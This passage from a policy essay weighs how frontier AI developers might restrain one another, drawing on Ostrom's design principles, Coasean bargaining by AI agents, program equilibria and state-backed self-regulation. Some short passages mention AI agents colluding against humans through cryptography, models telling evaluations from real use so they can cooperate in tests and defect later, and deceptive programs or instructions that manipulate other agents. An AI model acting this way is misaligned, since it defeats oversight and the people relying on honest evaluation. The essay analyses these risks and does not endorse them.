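3. Most of the people whom the rules affect can help change them. If they can't, the rules go out of date, because those who notice the problem are powerless to fix it.
4. Monitors watch the resource and its users, and answer to the users. Without them some people cheat in secret, and honest members who suspect it give up too.
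5. Penalties start small and grow with repetition or seriousness. A harsh first fine can turn a usually honest farmer, who slipped in a desperate week, against the whole system.
6. Disputes go to a cheap, local and quick forum. Even a rule that each household must send one person to clean the canal leaves room for argument. If one household gets away with sending a child, others will copy it until the canal silts up.
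7. Governments respect the group's right to organise. Otherwise anybody who dislikes a rule can ask an official to overturn it.
8. Larger systems have several layers, each handling problems of its own size. Good rules for a side canal are useless if nobody governs the river that feeds it.

Monitoring raises Olson's problem again, since one person does the work of watching and punishing while everyone benefits. Ostrom's answer is that the watcher also learns something useful. Most people in her cases kept to the rules as long as most others did, so a farmer who checked on his neighbours learned whether it still made sense for him to comply. In the assurance game described earlier, this is how A finds out whether B is likely enough to take care. Ostrom did not think trust or reputation was enough, because every long-lived group she studied put effort into watching and punishing. She agreed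 with Hobbes that agreements need enforcement, but found that the group could enforce them itself.

### Talk and fines in the laboratory

In a village, conversation, trust and fines occur together, so it is hard to tell which of them matters. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, separated them in an experiment. In each round, eight players divided tokens between a safe investment and a shared resource. If they put *X* tokens into the shared resource, the group earned 18*X* − 0.25*X*² cents more than the safe investment would have paid. This gain peaks at 324 cents with 36 tokens and falls to zero at 72. But players split the proceeds in proportion to the tokens each put in, so each was tempted to add more. If all eight followed only their own interest, they would put in 64 tokens and gain 128 cents, about 40% of the maximum.

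In some treatments, a player could pay a fee to fine another player. When each player had 25 tokens a round, the groups did as follows.

| What the players could do | Share of the possible gain | Share left after fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | 21% | 21% |
| Talk once | 55% | 55% |
| Talk repeatedly | 73% | 73% |
| Fine each other, without talking | 37% | 9% |
| Talk once, with a system of fines imposed on them | 85% | 67% |
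| Talk once and choose to have fines | 93% | 90% |

Talking alone helped players far more than Hobbes would have predicted. Fines alone left them worse off than having no fines, because they spent so much punishing one another. The best results came from groups that talked and then chose to have fines, which is roughly what Valencia's farmers did.

However, the experimenters supplied some things that AI developers lack. Players received accurate reports of how much the group had put in, and nobody could refuse to pay a fine. The players also harmed only one another. A group that reached 90% of its possible gain had solved its own problem, but the experiment did not test whether it would neglect outsiders.

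### Counting the field cases

Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, checked the principles against later research. They coded 91 studies and 77 cases, and split three of the principles in two. The table shows how often each condition was present in the successful and the failed cases, excluding cases where the evidence was missing or unclear.

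| Condition | Present in successes | Present in failures |
|---|---|---|
| Clear membership | 31 of 33 | 8 of 30 |
| Clear limits to the resource | 22 of 26 | 9 of 16 |
| Rules that fit local conditions | 20 of 20 | 5 of 10 |
| Costs in proportion to benefits | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| A say in changing the rules | 20 of 26 | 7 of 23 |
| Monitors present | 32 of 35 | 10 of 28 |
| Monitors accountable to users | 27 of 29 | 1 of 9 |
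| Graduated penalties | 13 of 17 | 7 of 19 |
| Cheap dispute settlement | 26 of 28 | 8 of 14 |
| Recognised right to organise | 28 of 31 | 13 of 20 |
| Nested layers | 27 of 31 | 13 of 20 |

Every condition was more common in the successful cases. The difference was among the largest for accountable monitors and smallest for nested layers, where it narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. These are correlations, and cause can run the other way. One of the reviewed studies found that Indian forests with guards were in worse condition, apparently because villages hired guards once their forests were in trouble. All three reviewers worked at Indiana University, as Ostrom did, though they tried to limit bias by following each author's judgement over their own. Much of the criticism they found was theoretical. For example, some scholars thought the principle of clear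 boundaries was too rigid, since herders in the Sahel negotiate access to overlapping pastures as they go.

### The principles applied to AI developers

*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* applies the eight principles to data, computing power and models that people hold in common. The principles are harder to apply to frontier developers who need to restrain one another, and none fully holds for those developers.

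The first principle is only half met. The few companies that can train a frontier model are well known, but they cannot keep newcomers out. Ostrom warned that people who cannot exclude others lose interest in a resource's future, because others may destroy it anyway. A developer that expects a rival to cause a catastrophe has the same reason to stop holding back.

It is unclear whether AI developers could write rules that both fit local conditions and share the burden fairly. They know their own systems better than any ministry does, so they could probably write rules that work in practice. But a ban on publishing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, would badly hurt a company that gives its models away and hardly affect one that sells access. Similar differences helped prevent the fishers of Bodrum, in Turkey, from agreeing on rules for their shared fishery.

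Developers could easily satisfy the third principle among themselves by giving each other a vote. But the principle fails for the outsiders their decisions endanger, whom Ostrom's analysis does not cover.

Monitoring fails for now because developers can see one another's products but not one another's training runs or internal tests. Embedded evaluators might fix that, but making them accountable to the users may not keep them strict. Farmers wanted a strict guard because theft left them with less water, whereas a developer may prefer a lenient evaluator, as Karpf worried. One of the conditions with the most support in the field could therefore make things worse if "users" means the companies, so the evaluators would have to answer to the people at risk.

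Developers have no agreed scale of penalties, so they don't meet the fifth principle either. They could create one by contract, starting with a warning and ending with expulsion from a group that shares security information. But small first penalties make sense only if the group can survive a first offence. Ostrom describes a drought in the Japanese village of Shiwa, when breaking a dike to steal water could do so much harm that all the adult men patrolled every night. Some breaches by an AI developer could also be too harmful for a small first penalty to make sense.

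The parties also lack a cheap forum for disputes. Hugging Face has asked OpenAI directly for computing power, while California has gone to court. This gap is probably the easiest to fill, since companies routinely agree to arbitration in their contracts.

It is unclear whether developers have the right to organise. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit output, and an agreement to train or release fewer models might count as one. Even if the American federal government promised not to object, state attorneys general and private companies could sue.

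The eighth principle, nested layers of governance, is met within some countries but not between them. Companies, industry bodies, American states and national governments all make rules for AI, but no layer with binding authority covers every country where frontier developers work.

### Racing to the top and slowing down without permission

Amodei hopes that competition can spread good safety practices voluntarily, in what he calls a "race to the top". A developer that adopts a safety measure attracts staff who want to work somewhere responsible and customers who want a reliable product, and its competitors copy the measure to avoid losing them. One example he gives is interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. He says it helped Anthropic recruit researchers and that other companies then did more of it.

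In the prisoner's dilemma in the first section, a developer gained 1 unit by cutting corners. If cutting corners also drove away staff and customers worth more than 1 unit, the developer would do better by taking care, and the dilemma would disappear without a state. The incentive can last even after every developer adopts a safety measure, because one that then dropped it would stand out. But this only works for measures that staff or customers can see and that cost less than the reputation is worth. Customers will pay for a model that doesn't delete their files, but they have much less reason to pay extra for one that makes a pandemic on another continent slightly less likely. Amodei himself proposes compulsory tests and waiting periods, which implies that he doesn't expect the race to the top to be enough.

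David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, thinks the leading companies need no such law. Townhall (2026), a conservative outlet, quotes his post of 13 September, in which he responded to Amodei's call to "pace the frontier", meaning to deliberately slow gains in capability so that safety work can keep up. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had agreed with Amodei. Sacks told them to go ahead. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI have "a duopoly on frontier intelligence" by market share, revenue growth and capability, so they can slow down without anyone's permission if their unreleased models frighten them. He added that doing so would be good business, because a damaging cyberattack could expose them to huge product-liability claims and customers already avoid models that behave unpredictably. If the companies instead insisted on regulation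 as a condition of slowing down, he would take it as a bid for "regulatory capture", in which an industry bends the rules to its own advantage.

Sacks's argument relies on the group being small. Two companies can watch each other closely, and each might gain enough from a slowdown to justify its share of the cost, much as in Olson's privileged groups. If Sacks is right about the duopoly, direct talks between the two chief executives could achieve more than years of legislation.

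But a duopoly in September might not last through a long slowdown. If the two companies paused for longer than the few months that Amodei thinks separate the leading American companies, a third could overtake them. Sacks points out that both companies claim their lead is widening, which would give them more time. Townhall endorses his post but calls AI one of the most competitive sectors in America, which is hard to reconcile with a duopoly.

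Sacks also underestimates the obstacles to an agreement between Anthropic and OpenAI. Each still has reason to wait for the other to slow down first. He says the easiest way not to build superintelligence is for the two companies to agree not to build it, and he dismisses the idea that they need any relief from antitrust law to do so. But his post doesn't bind the people who enforce that law, and they would have grounds for suspicion, since two dominant companies that agree to release less can also charge more. Ostrom excluded groups with market power from her analysis because their decisions affect other people too. The market power that would let Anthropic and OpenAI slow the frontier by themselves also makes it difficult for outsiders to tell whether they are being cautious or acting as a cartel.

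### From local commons to global risks

Ostrom thought self-governance could work beyond small communities. She defended polycentric governance, in which many independent decision-making bodies with overlapping authority make rules and adjust to one another. The idea grew out of her husband Vincent Ostrom's work on American cities, where reformers wanted to merge overlapping local services into single authorities. In "A Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change" (2009), she applied it to climate change, which many people thought only a world treaty could solve.

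She argued that cities, companies, regions and countries should not wait for one another. They can try different policies at the same time, and others can copy what works. They know things about their own conditions that a distant authority doesn't. If one of them chooses badly or gives up, the rest can carry on, whereas a failed treaty leaves nothing. Many also benefit directly, for example through cleaner air or lower fuel bills. She admitted that some would still free-ride and that polluters might move to places with weaker rules, and she did not consider local efforts a complete substitute for a global agreement.

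*Governing the Commons* includes a case that shows how a single authority can fail. San Bernardino County in California has 15 groundwater basins, only some of them connected. In 1966 a regional agency went to court to settle water rights across a large part of the county as if it had only one basin. Large pumpers fell out with small ones, and supporters of growth fell out with opponents. The case was abandoned in 1974 with the overpumping unsolved. Around Los Angeles, users of smaller basins had reached their own settlements and then formed joint bodies that built on those settlements.

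In a polycentric system for AI, developers would try different safeguards while states and countries tried different laws. If one regulator became too close to the industry, another could still act, as California has. But this redundancy does more to keep the system of rules working than to protect the public. A city that cuts its emissions reduces warming a little even if its neighbour does nothing, whereas a careful country is still exposed to a dangerous model released in a neighbouring country.

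Critics also object that Ostrom's cases were local, changed slowly and left room for mistakes, and she largely agreed. She wrote in 1990 that outside changes may come too quickly for a group to adjust its rules. In "Revisiting the Commons" (1999), she and four co-authors observed that people who ruined a local resource could once move elsewhere, but that there is only one planet to experiment on. "The Struggle to Govern the Commons" (2003), which she wrote with Thomas Dietz and Paul Stern, lists a moderate pace of change among the conditions that make a commons easier to govern. Alanya's fishers took over ten years to get their rules right, while the more dangerous swarm of agents that Amodei fears may be a year or less away.

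Ostrom's reply to the problem of scale is nesting, in which small groups handle what they can observe directly and larger bodies handle problems that affect several groups. In the Philippines, for example, a federation of nine irrigation communities organised work on their shared dam and canals. Members owed an average of about 39 days of unpaid labour in 1980, some of it dangerous, and attendance was about 94%. An AI equivalent might nest company rules within industry standards, industry standards within national laws, and national laws within an international agreement.

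Nesting is also the principle with the weakest support in the count by Cox and colleagues, and its upper layers are often governments, as they were above Spain's canals. The top layer of the AI version would be only an agreement between governments. Nesting also does little to make joint decisions faster. A company can change its testing rules within a week, but a change that several companies and countries must make together gets slower with each layer that has to agree. Trying many approaches at once helps people learn from small failures such as the July attack, but it doesn't protect them if one of the failures is the catastrophe itself.

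## The case for AI tools in place of state coordination

Ostrom's farmers and fishers could bargain because they were few and lived near one another. An agreement among a billion people would cost more to negotiate than most of them would gain. This is one reason Olson's latent groups, such as the public, often rely on a state. According to several recent proposals, the public might be able to look after its own interests without a state if AI agents could find the people a decision affects, learn what they want and strike a deal for a fraction of a penny each.

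### Coase and the cost of a bargain

The theory behind these proposals goes back to Coase (1960), who argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* against treating every harmful activity as something for the state to tax or forbid. He pointed out that preventing harm to one party harms the other. Cattle that stray onto a neighbour's land hurt the farmer, but keeping them off hurts the rancher, so the aim should be to avoid the more serious harm.

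In Coase's example, a rancher's third steer tramples $3 worth of crops. If the rancher is liable for the damage, the steer costs him $3. If he isn't, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to get rid of it, which he gives up by keeping it. Either way, he keeps the steer only if it is worth at least $3 to him, so the law affects who ends up richer but not how many cattle there are. With clear rights and free bargaining, people reach the most valuable arrangement whoever holds the rights at the start. Economists later named this the Coase theorem.

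Suppose a developer would gain 50 by releasing a model early, and the extra risk would cost 1,000 people 0.1 each, or 100 in all, so waiting is better by 50. If the people have a right to refuse, the developer would have to pay them at least 100 for their consent, so it waits. If the developer has a right to release, the people can pay it to wait.

Whether people pay the developer to delay release depends on transaction costs, which are the costs of finding partners, bargaining, and checking and enforcing an agreement. At 0.2 a person, these costs total 200, which is more than the harm from early release, so nobody makes a deal and the developer releases early. At 0.001 a person, they total 1, and the people can buy a delay for between 50 and 99, where the upper limit is the 100 of harm they avoid minus the transaction costs. The break-even point is 0.05 a person, where transaction costs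 total 50 and equal the value the deal creates.

When bargaining is expensive, the law's starting point also decides the outcome. A right to refuse gives the better result here. But if early release were worth 150 to the developer, it should go ahead. With bargaining costs of 0.2 a person, the same right would block it, because the developer would have to spend 300 to get everyone's consent. A legislature has to guess which case it faces. When bargaining is cheap, the parties can correct a wrong guess themselves.

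The example assumes that everyone knows how much they would lose from early release. In reality, that 0.1 might stand for a one-in-a-million chance of losing 100,000, and experts' estimates of that chance could differ by a factor of a thousand. The example also assumes that somebody can stop the developer from taking the money and releasing anyway. Finally, it assumes that everyone at risk, including children and people abroad, takes part in the negotiation, and that none of them leaves others to pay.

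Coase called the assumption that bargaining costs nothing "very unrealistic". He thought economists overestimated the benefits of regulation, but that it was particularly likely to help when a harm such as factory smoke affects many people, because private deals are then so expensive. AI agents that bargain cheaply on people's behalf would therefore remove the main reason he gave for government action.

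Economists have argued about the theorem ever since, and *The Coase Theorem at Sixty* (Medema, 2020) finds its meaning still ambiguous. One difficulty is that deals among three or more parties can be unstable. Suppose three developers would gain a total of 10 from a common safety standard, while any two could gain a total of 7 by leaving out the third. However the three split the 10, some pair receives less than 7 and would do better by leaving. The excluded developer can then win one of them back with a better offer, and the process can repeat. *The Coase Theorem and Ideal Exchanges* (2025) treats this instability as a direct challenge to broad versions of the theorem, though Coase said such examples had not changed his views. AI agents could make the instability worse by making renegotiation easier, because the effort of renegotiating is part of what holds real deals together.

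Some bargaining costs also come from the parties themselves. Barry, Hatfield and Kominers argue in *Coasean Keep-away* that these costs can be high even when nothing obvious stands in the way of a deal, because some of them are voluntary. For example, a developer that expected to lose by negotiating could refuse to talk to anyone's agent. Governments face a different obstacle, because cooperation between states is generally inefficient unless they can make side payments, as Kennard, Krainin and Ramsay find in *Coasian Bargaining in World Politics*. It is hard to imagine the US Congress paying China to slow its AI development, however little the negotiations cost.

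### Krier's personal advocates

Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, makes the case for agents with the most enthusiasm. Seb Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind, though he wrote in a personal capacity. He imagines that everyone will have an AI agent that acts as a tireless advocate, and a deal would go roughly like this:

1. The agent learns its owner's wishes through conversation and experience. It might know that she tolerates loud music on Saturdays but not on Sundays.
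2. It turns those wishes into terms that other agents can read. If her child has asthma, it sets a high price for diesel vehicles that enter her street.
3. Other agents respond. A delivery truck's agent compares the fee with the cost of another route. If a neighbour in labour needs to reach the hospital, the residents' agents drop the price to zero.
4. Software settles the bill. It can hold the money in escrow, meaning that neither side can touch it until both have done their part, and it can keep a record of who cheats.

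People with a common interest could also bargain together. Krier suggests that agents representing 10,000 residents could agree almost instantly on a joint price for accepting a factory's emissions. In the release example, the 1,000 people facing the developer could bargain as a group in the same way. For matters such as the character of a neighbourhood, he would have agents vote with equal weight instead of bidding, so that the rich don't win everything.

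A single resident could still hold out for an absurd sum. To prevent this, Krier proposes a voluntary "bargaining club". Each member privately enters the lowest price they would accept, and software combines the entries into one offer that pays everyone the same price. He expects members to be honest because an inflated demand might prevent a deal. But if every member has to consent, the common price must be at least the highest one entered, so the most demanding member can raise it by exaggerating. Krier also wants chronic exaggerators to pay a recurring fee based on the price they claim, and people who veto a project to compensate those who lose from the veto. Both rules need someone who can make an unwilling person pay. A club can threaten to expel members, but that threat doesn't work on a resident who never joined.

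Krier does not want to abolish the state. He calls it a "framework guarantor" and leaves it these tasks:

- It protects people from violence, whether from a foreign army or a terrorist at home, and enforces the criminal law.
- It defines and enforces property rights, contract law and constitutional rights. If a delivery company refuses to pay the fee its agent agreed to, a court makes it pay.
- It decides, through democratic politics, who starts out with which rights, such as whether residents have a right to quiet or their neighbours have a right to make noise.
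- It bans actions that create catastrophic risks nobody can put a price on, such as man-made pandemics.

He also suggests that governments or charities could provide basic agents for people who cannot afford one, much as public defenders represent poor defendants.

Krier's proposal bans catastrophic risks, so much of the present dispute falls outside it. He accepts that a person who wants to release a pathogen will not bargain, and that AI agents can do little to stop him. So even in his proposal, the state must deal with misuse of AI for mass killing, and presumably with a catastrophic loss of control too. Agents would replace the regulation of harms that can be priced, such as noise, fumes and ugly buildings. They could also handle the harms from a slightly unreliable product, but before release such a product may look the same as a model that could help start a pandemic, and somebody has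 to decide which one a developer is about to ship. Krier opposes a government monopoly over AI labs, yet his proposal needs a government that can make that judgement.

### The frictions agents would add

Even for harms that have a price, agents may create new transaction costs as they remove old ones. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, the economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect agents to make searching, communicating and contracting much cheaper, but treat the overall effect on welfare as an empirical question. They write mostly about shopping, hiring and housing, and start from Coase's 1937 essay on why firms exist rather than his later work on harm.

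Agents have some real advantages as negotiators. They don't get tired or impatient, and one agent can run many negotiations at once and start them very early. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of haggling in January 2026 over a rental for the summer of 2027. But they also expect several new problems:

- Congestion: when applying for a job costs nothing, employers drown in applications. An agency that invited the public to negotiate over every model release could have the same trouble.
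- Price obfuscation: sellers facing sharper buyers may work harder to hide what things really cost. Many economists predicted that the internet would make prices converge, and it largely didn't.
- Fake identities: one person can run thousands of agents that pose as different people. If the developer in the release example owed 0.1 to everyone affected, a fraudster with 10,000 invented residents could claim 1,000.
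- Steering: a platform may supply the agent and tilt its advice towards the platform's own interests, or restrict access for agents that users bring from elsewhere.

Platforms could charge a small fee for each post or application to deter floods of them. Digital identity schemes, such as a European government scheme and a private project that scans irises, could expose fake people. Both remedies bring back some of the expense and effort that agents were supposed to remove, and the identity schemes also bring back an authority that decides who counts as a person.

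Another worry is that some parties will have better agents than others. Krier argues that agents will soon be cheap for everybody, and notes that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. Shahidi and colleagues agree that software costs almost nothing to copy, but they point out that an agent's performance may depend on how much computing power it uses. If so, good representation could cost more when the stakes are higher. A frontier developer would then be the best-represented party in almost any negotiation over its own models, because it has so much computing power.

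### A state agency's bet on coordination

The British government is funding some of the missing tools through its research funding agency, ARIA. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* (2026) sets out the thesis of a programme worth nearly £50 million, and draws on Krier and on Shahidi and colleagues. It claims that AI is already "collapsing" the costs of finding partners, negotiating and enforcing agreements, but that agents lack a secure way to deal with strangers who may be trying to cheat them.

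ARIA divides an agent's work into four parts. The agent finds out what its user wants to protect, negotiates terms with other agents, chooses or designs a security procedure to enforce those terms, and reports back with evidence of what happened. One application is "verifiable forgetting", in which a lender's agent would prove that it had deleted a borrower's financial history after deciding on a loan. In AI safety, a similar tool might let a developer show its test results to an outside evaluator without the evaluator keeping a copy.

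The thesis makes an especially bold bet that coordination can be treated separately from alignment (whether an agent does what its user wants), and that progress is possible even with misaligned agents. That is reasonable for a payment system, which can stop a dishonest agent from spending money it doesn't have. It is less reassuring for a negotiation about safety, because a secure contract will carry out terms that a misaligned agent should never have accepted. ARIA's list of risks includes agents that use cryptography to collude against humans.

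Most of this is still to come. ARIA plans to open an "Arena" in early 2027, a physical space in Britain where agents will trade, make payments and operate machines while rival teams try to exploit them. The thesis argues that no AI lab or profit-making company could run a neutral testing ground like this. Even if the tools eventually replace some state coordination, a state is paying to develop them, partly because private companies have little reason to supply public goods such as open tools and neutral tests.

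### What works now

Using agents to settle the release example would involve four jobs, and the technology is further along for some than for others.

| Job | Exists, at least in trials | Proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing out preferences | Models that predict a person's survey answers after a long interview | Agents that keep track of someone's wishes and speak for them |
| Finding common ground | AI mediators that draft statements for small groups | Continuous deliberation among millions of agents |
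| Negotiating | Agents that bargain over simple purchases | Coalitions of residents that form in seconds |
| Committing | Automatic escrow for payments, and small programs that read one another's code | Agents that can bind themselves to future behaviour in ways others can trust |

Models have become fairly good at the first job. In "Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People" (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and built an agent from each transcript. The agents predicted people's answers to a standard social survey 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. But the survey covered subjects most people already have opinions about. Shahidi and colleagues warn that people often cannot state their preferences fully, and that small errors multiply when a choice has many dimensions. Few people have a settled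 view of what they would accept in return for a slightly higher risk of catastrophe, so their agents would have no settled preference to report.

The best-known AI system for finding common ground is the "Habermas Machine", named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described it in "AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation" (2024). They put people in Britain into small groups to discuss divisive public questions, and each member wrote an opinion. One language model drafted many possible group statements, another predicted how each member would rank them, and a voting rule picked the winner. Members then criticised that statement, and the system revised it.

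The experiments had 5,734 participants. They preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time and rated the machine's statements as clearer and less biased. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points on average after the process. A virtual citizens' assembly with a representative British sample gave similar results.

A 56% preference for the machine is modest, and the human mediators were ordinary participants, not professionals. The machine's main advantage is that it can serve thousands of groups at once. But the participants were only endorsing a paragraph, and agreeing to it didn't require anyone to delay a product or pay a bill.

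Later work extended the approach. In "Supernotes" (2025), Soham De and colleagues used a language model to merge the notes volunteers write under misleading posts on X. Participants preferred the merged note to the best existing one about 75% of the time. In "Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making" (2025), Daniel Jarrett and colleagues trained models to stand in for individuals in a similar search for consensus, and concluded this was feasible. A model that reproduces what someone would probably say in a discussion is closer to Krier's advocates, but it still has no authority to accept a deal for that person.

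AI agents have done less well at negotiation. "Magentic Marketplace" (2025), a Microsoft study, tested them in a simulated market where customers' agents dealt with agents for competing businesses. The best models came close to the ideal outcome when searching was easy, but did much worse as the market grew. All of them tended to accept the first offer they received, which made replying quickly 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as making a better offer. Coase's argument relies on people finding the most valuable deal, and a buyer that accepts the first offer won't find it. Newer models may well do better, since this looks more like a correctable flaw than a limit in principle.

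### Agents that read one another's code

Committing is the hardest job, because non-binding promises don't change the payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma. In the first section's version, a developer gets 3 if it alone cuts corners, 2 if both developers take care and 0 if both cut corners. In "Program Equilibrium" (2004), the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed that software agents could cooperate in such a dilemma even if they meet only once and no one punishes cheating.

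Each player submits a program that reads the other player's program and then moves on its player's behalf. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) gives a simple example, the CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and otherwise defects. If developers A and B both submit CliqueBots, both programs take care and each developer gets 2. If A submits anything else, B's program cuts corners and A gets 0 at best. Neither developer gains by switching programs, so the pair is stable. Tennenholtz called such a pair a program equilibrium.

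CliqueBots are brittle, since two honest programs that differ by a single space will defect against each other. A sturdier program simulates the other program and copies its move. Two of these would simulate each other forever, so each one has a small probability, ε, of cooperating without running a simulation. When two meet, the chain of simulations eventually ends in cooperation, and each program in the chain copies that move. With ε at 0.1, a program that always cuts corners gets 3 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise, an average of 0.3, compared with 2 for an honest one.

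The simple version fails with three players because each program simulates two others, so each simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average. For a small ε this is nearly two, so the simulations multiply instead of dying out. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* solves this by giving all the programs the same random numbers, but somebody has to supply numbers that everyone trusts.

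Reading code makes cooperation possible but not certain. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) notes that players may also submit programs that ignore the other side, so two programs that always cut corners are stable too, and the players still have to settle on the better pair. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022), by Andrew Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell, adds that intuition is a poor guide to how programs that read each other's code will behave, since some designs that look certain to defect against each other turn out to cooperate.

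Researchers have started to test the idea with language models. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), models wrote programs to play simple games and exchanged the code before play. The best models scored above 85% on a test of reasoning about such programs. The study also had a mixed population of models play repeated rounds, with some told to cooperate, some to deceive and some to maximise their own payoff. The population settled into approximate program equilibria, in which no model could gain much by changing its program.

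A program that reads its counterpart imperfectly can still make cheating unprofitable. Suppose each developer's program recognises an honest counterpart 85% of the time and cuts corners when it does not. Two honest developers then have an average payoff of 1.7 each. A cheat's average payoff is 3 times its probability of passing as honest, so cheating is the better choice only if that probability exceeds about 57%. A program written to deceive might pass that often, and a reader's high score on ordinary test programs is little evidence of how often a deceptive one would fool it.

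The models in that study wrote short programs that another model could read. But a language model's own behaviour comes from billions of numbers that nobody can read as a programmer reads code. Two copies of one model may also behave differently if their owners give them different instructions. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* suggests treating the written instructions as the program, but a model can respond differently to the same instructions, and cleverly worded text in one agent's instructions might manipulate another agent that reads them.

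Simulation works only if the program cannot distinguish it from the real interaction. In "Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated" (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues found that frontier models could distinguish tests from real use with accuracy well above chance. A model with that ability could cooperate in the simulation and defect afterwards. Each side also has to know that the program it inspected is the one the other side runs.

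A frontier developer is run by people, not programs, but it could delegate a narrow decision to code, such as unlocking a shared safety fund when its rivals pay in. It cannot delegate a promise to train its next model carefully, because its staff could still break that promise in ways the code doesn't control. ARIA dropped game theory as a core part of its research agenda in February 2026, although it still wants to fund work on credible commitments. If that work succeeds, it will also help companies that want their pricing agents to commit to not competing with one another.

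## The case for self-regulation with a state behind it

Code cannot make a developer's staff keep a promise about how they will train a model, but the prospect of government intervention might. Some scholars therefore reject the choice between a state and coordination. They think private arrangements can do most of the governing if there is a state backstop, meaning a government's standing power to impose or enforce rules if these arrangements fail.

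The political scientist Mansbridge (2014), in *The Role of the State in Governing the Commons*, found such backstops inside Ostrom's own cases. She lists four things a state can do for people who govern a shared resource:

1. It threatens to impose a solution if they cannot agree on one.
2. It supplies fairly neutral facts, since people tend to believe whatever version suits them.
3. It provides a setting where they can negotiate cheaply and make enforceable agreements.
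4. It helps to check compliance and punish breaches.

California did all four in the West Basin, an underground reservoir near Los Angeles that was filling with seawater because its users pumped out too much. Ostrom recounts that three water producers went to court in 1945 to make everyone cut back. The court asked a state agency to find out how much each of more than 500 producers was taking and how much they could safely take in total. The agency put the safe yield at 30,000 acre-feet a year (an acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres). By 1952 the producers were pumping 90,000, so the agency recommended a cut of two-thirds.

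Even producers who favoured joint cuts opposed one that large, but they knew the court might order it if they failed to agree. Their engineers thought the producers could manage cuts of 25 to 30% without serious economic harm. The producers then drafted an assurance contract, a pledge that binds only if enough others make it too. It required signatures from holders of 80% of the water rights, and had them by November 1954. The court approved the deal and appointed an official to check the pumping. The city of Hawthorne refused to sign, and by 1960 it was pumping over 2,250 acre-feet a year beyond its allotment, which lowered the water level under its neighbours. Hawthorne was not bound until the court issued its final judgment in 1961.

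The threat produced an agreement, but the case took 16 years and the judgment allowed pumping of about 64,000 acre-feet a year, more than twice the safe yield. The producers were counting on imported water and injection wells to make up the difference. AI developers who settled for twice the safe level of risk would have no similar way to offset the excess.

Anthony and Campbell (2011), in *States, social capital and cooperation*, also discuss the failed cases that Ostrom studied. They argue that local arrangements in Turkey, Sri Lanka and Nova Scotia collapsed because governments would not enforce the users' own rules. This goes further than Ostrom did, at least for Bodrum in Turkey, where she blamed no single cause. They add that states can help without threatening anyone. When American chip makers wanted a joint research centre in the 1980s, at an estimated cost of $1 billion, the Department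 of Defense agreed to pay half and the government exempted the project from antitrust law. A similar exemption could reduce the antitrust barrier to an agreement between AI developers.

### How a threat changes the payoff

In the prisoner's dilemma in the first section, a developer gained 1 unit by cutting corners. Suppose the government threatens any developer that does so with a penalty of 5 units. The threat works if the developer thinks its chance of being penalized is above 20%. If the government notices half of all breaches and acts on a third of those, the chance is about 17%, and the developer still gains on average by cutting corners. The government could fix this by getting better at noticing breaches or more willing to act on them. If it almost never notices breaches, or almost never acts on those it notices, even an enormous penalty has little effect.

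The threat is often a new law that would burden the whole industry, careful and careless firms alike. Anthony and Campbell borrow the phrase "whip in the window" for this kind of threat. American milk distributors, for example, formed associations to police milk quality after their lies angered customers and farmers.

Threatening a whole industry with regulation creates its own collective-action problem. Suppose each of six developers would lose 5 units under a new law. A developer that cuts corners gains 1 unit but makes the law 10 percentage points more likely. Its own expected loss from the law rises by only 0.5 units, so it goes ahead. The expected loss across all six rises by 3 units, so the other five have good reason to punish it. The threat of regulation therefore gives an industry a motive to police itself, but the industry still has to create a way to punish developers that cut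 corners.

### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

After the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, American utilities feared heavy federal intervention, and many believed that one more accident anywhere could close every plant. That December they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's reactors. In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees describes INPO as a surprising success for self-regulation.

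Taylor and Wolak (2012), in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*, explain how INPO worked. Its teams assessed each plant's staff, equipment, procedures and management. Once a year, in what one executive called "management by embarrassment", INPO's president showed the utilities' assembled chief executives each company's name and its grade, from one to five.

Embarrassment was not enough to bring change at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. INPO found serious problems there and found them again a year later. A stern letter and a private meeting with the owner's chief executive achieved little. INPO then formed an industry panel, whose harsh criticism led the company's board to push its top managers into early retirement. But INPO was pressing a company whose reactors were already idle, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, had ordered the plant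 to shut in 1987 after learning that operators slept on duty. The case is therefore weaker evidence that INPO could enforce its advice than observers often suggest.

No American reactor has had a major accident since 1979, and unplanned shutdowns became rarer. Plants produced about 91% of their maximum output in 2010, up from under 50% in the early 1970s. Taylor and Wolak give INPO much of the credit for these improvements, along with mergers, standard procedures and pricing rules that rewarded reliability. Nobody has cleanly separated these effects.

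Nuclear utilities also had less reason to take risks than AI developers do. Regulators set the prices most of them could charge, so running an unsafe reactor would have earned a utility little extra profit. Taylor and Wolak worry about plants that now sell into wholesale markets, where electricity that costs about $15 per megawatt-hour to produce has occasionally sold for $3,000. An AI developer with a leading model has a similar incentive to take risks for as long as its lead lasts.

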